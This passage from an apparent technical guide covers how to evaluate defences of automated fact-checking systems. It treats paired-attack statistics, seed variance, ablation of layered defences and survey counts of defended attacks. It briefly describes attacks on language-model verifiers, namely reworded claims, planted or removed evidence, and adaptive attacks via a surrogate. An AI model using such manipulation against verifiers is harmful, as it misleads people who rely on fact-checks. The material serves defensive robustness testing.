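The 900 attacks that had the same outcome on both models don't affect the difference. It depends only on the b = 80 attacks that the defence stopped and the c = 20 that began to work. With n attacks in total, the interval is

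(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives 6 ± 1.9 points, or roughly 4 to 8. About 250 paired attacks with the same pattern would be as informative as 1,000 separate attacks on each model. Pairing helps because stronger attacks tend to work on both models. It also identifies the 20 attacks that work only against the defended model, which may reveal a weakness that the defence introduced.

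In this example, a hundred paired attacks would still be too few to show that the gain is real. Eight attacks would stop working and two would start working, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance about 11% of the time.

These formulas treat every attack as independent, so ten rewordings of one claim should not count as ten attacks. The defender can instead resample whole claims at random a few thousand times, recalculate the difference each time, and take the middle 95% of the results.

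The interval also leaves out the randomness of training. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems* trained its smaller models, including Longformer, from three random seeds. Longformer's accuracy on ClimateFEVER had a standard deviation of 6.6 points, more than the gain in the example above. A defender should train several defended and undefended versions, run the same attacks on all of them, and report how much the gain varies.

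Wrong or debatable labels add uncertainty. The study treats gaps below about 5 points as too small to interpret because its annotators often disagreed. A defender whose test set has more reliable labels can use a lower threshold.

### Testing the layers together

A full defence might combine adversarial training, a claim filter and an evidence filter. The gain from each one alone doesn't show how well they work together, because that depends on whether they stop the same attacks.

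Suppose 300 of 1,000 attacks mislead the undefended verifier. Training alone stops 150 of them, and the evidence filter alone stops 150. Adding these gains would suggest that no attacks succeed against the two defenses combined, while multiplying the failure rates (0.5 × 0.5 × 300) would suggest that 75 do. The true number depends on how many of the same attacks the two defenses stop.

| | Layers stop the same attacks | Layers work independently | Layers stop different attacks |
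|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped by both layers | 150 | 75 | 0 |
| Stopped by only one | 0 | 150 | 300 |
| Stopped by neither | 150 | 75 | 0 |

There is some reason to expect that the failures of different layers overlap heavily, at least when the layers are similar. The purifiers studied by Wang and colleagues worked by blurring, compression or image generation, yet attacks crafted through one purifier misled the classifier behind every other purifier on 58% to 96% of images. Mahmood and colleagues describe an earlier study that combined several weak image defences and found the combination was not strong against an attacker with full access. A claim filter and an evidence filter have less in common, so their failures may coincide less often.

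Even a complete record of what each layer stops is not enough to evaluate the combined defense, because one layer can change what the next receives. Restating a claim changes the search query and so the evidence retrieved. An evidence filter may remove the one sentence the verifier needs. A debiased verifier may follow planted evidence more readily, which would make the evidence filter more important than it was with the original verifier.

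The defender therefore has to run the combined system. Three layers allow eight combinations, but five are enough to answer the main questions: no layers, all three, and all three minus each one in turn. Each version should face the same claim attacks, evidence attacks and unaltered claims. The defender should also include attacks that target the claim and the evidence together, such as a rewording that hides the decisive page while a planted page takes its place. If removing a layer changes none of these results, that layer adds overhead without measurable protection. Finally, the defender should repeat the adaptive attack with all three layers added to the surrogate.

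When the full system fails, the defender can find the responsible stage by giving the verifier the correct evidence directly. If the verdict becomes correct, the search or the evidence filter was at fault, and a defence that improves only the verifier will not fix the error. Even without an attack, this substitution raised the accuracy of the language models in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems* by 14 to 22 points.

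### How much has been tested

Few attacks on fact-checking systems have a published defence, let alone one that has passed these checks. The 2025 survey by Liu and colleagues gives the following counts.

| What the attacker changes | Known attacks | Attacks with a published defence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 38 | 10 |
| Evidence | 13 | 2 |
| Both, as new pairs | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 53 | 13 |

Work on defences is very uneven across attacks. Seven methods address the mirror-image pairs of FEVER-Symmetric, and an eighth, Causal Walk, addresses similar pairs built from PolitiHop. The two evidence attacks on the list add irrelevant search results or remove part of the genuine evidence. The survey therefore lists no defence against false evidence, although researchers have since tested filters such as GLAD.

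An attack counts as defended if researchers tested a remedy for it, even if the remedy helped only a little. CLEVER, which subtracts a claim-only model's output, accounts for three of the ten claim attacks. With CLEVER, BERT was still wrong on almost a third of the claims in the Adversarial set. An attack can also count as defended even if no one tested the remedy with transferred examples or an adaptive attacker.

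Liu and colleagues add that the field has no common benchmark with standard models, measures and limits on what an attacker may change. Until one exists, defenders can't rank gains reported in different studies and have to compare the methods on their own verifier.
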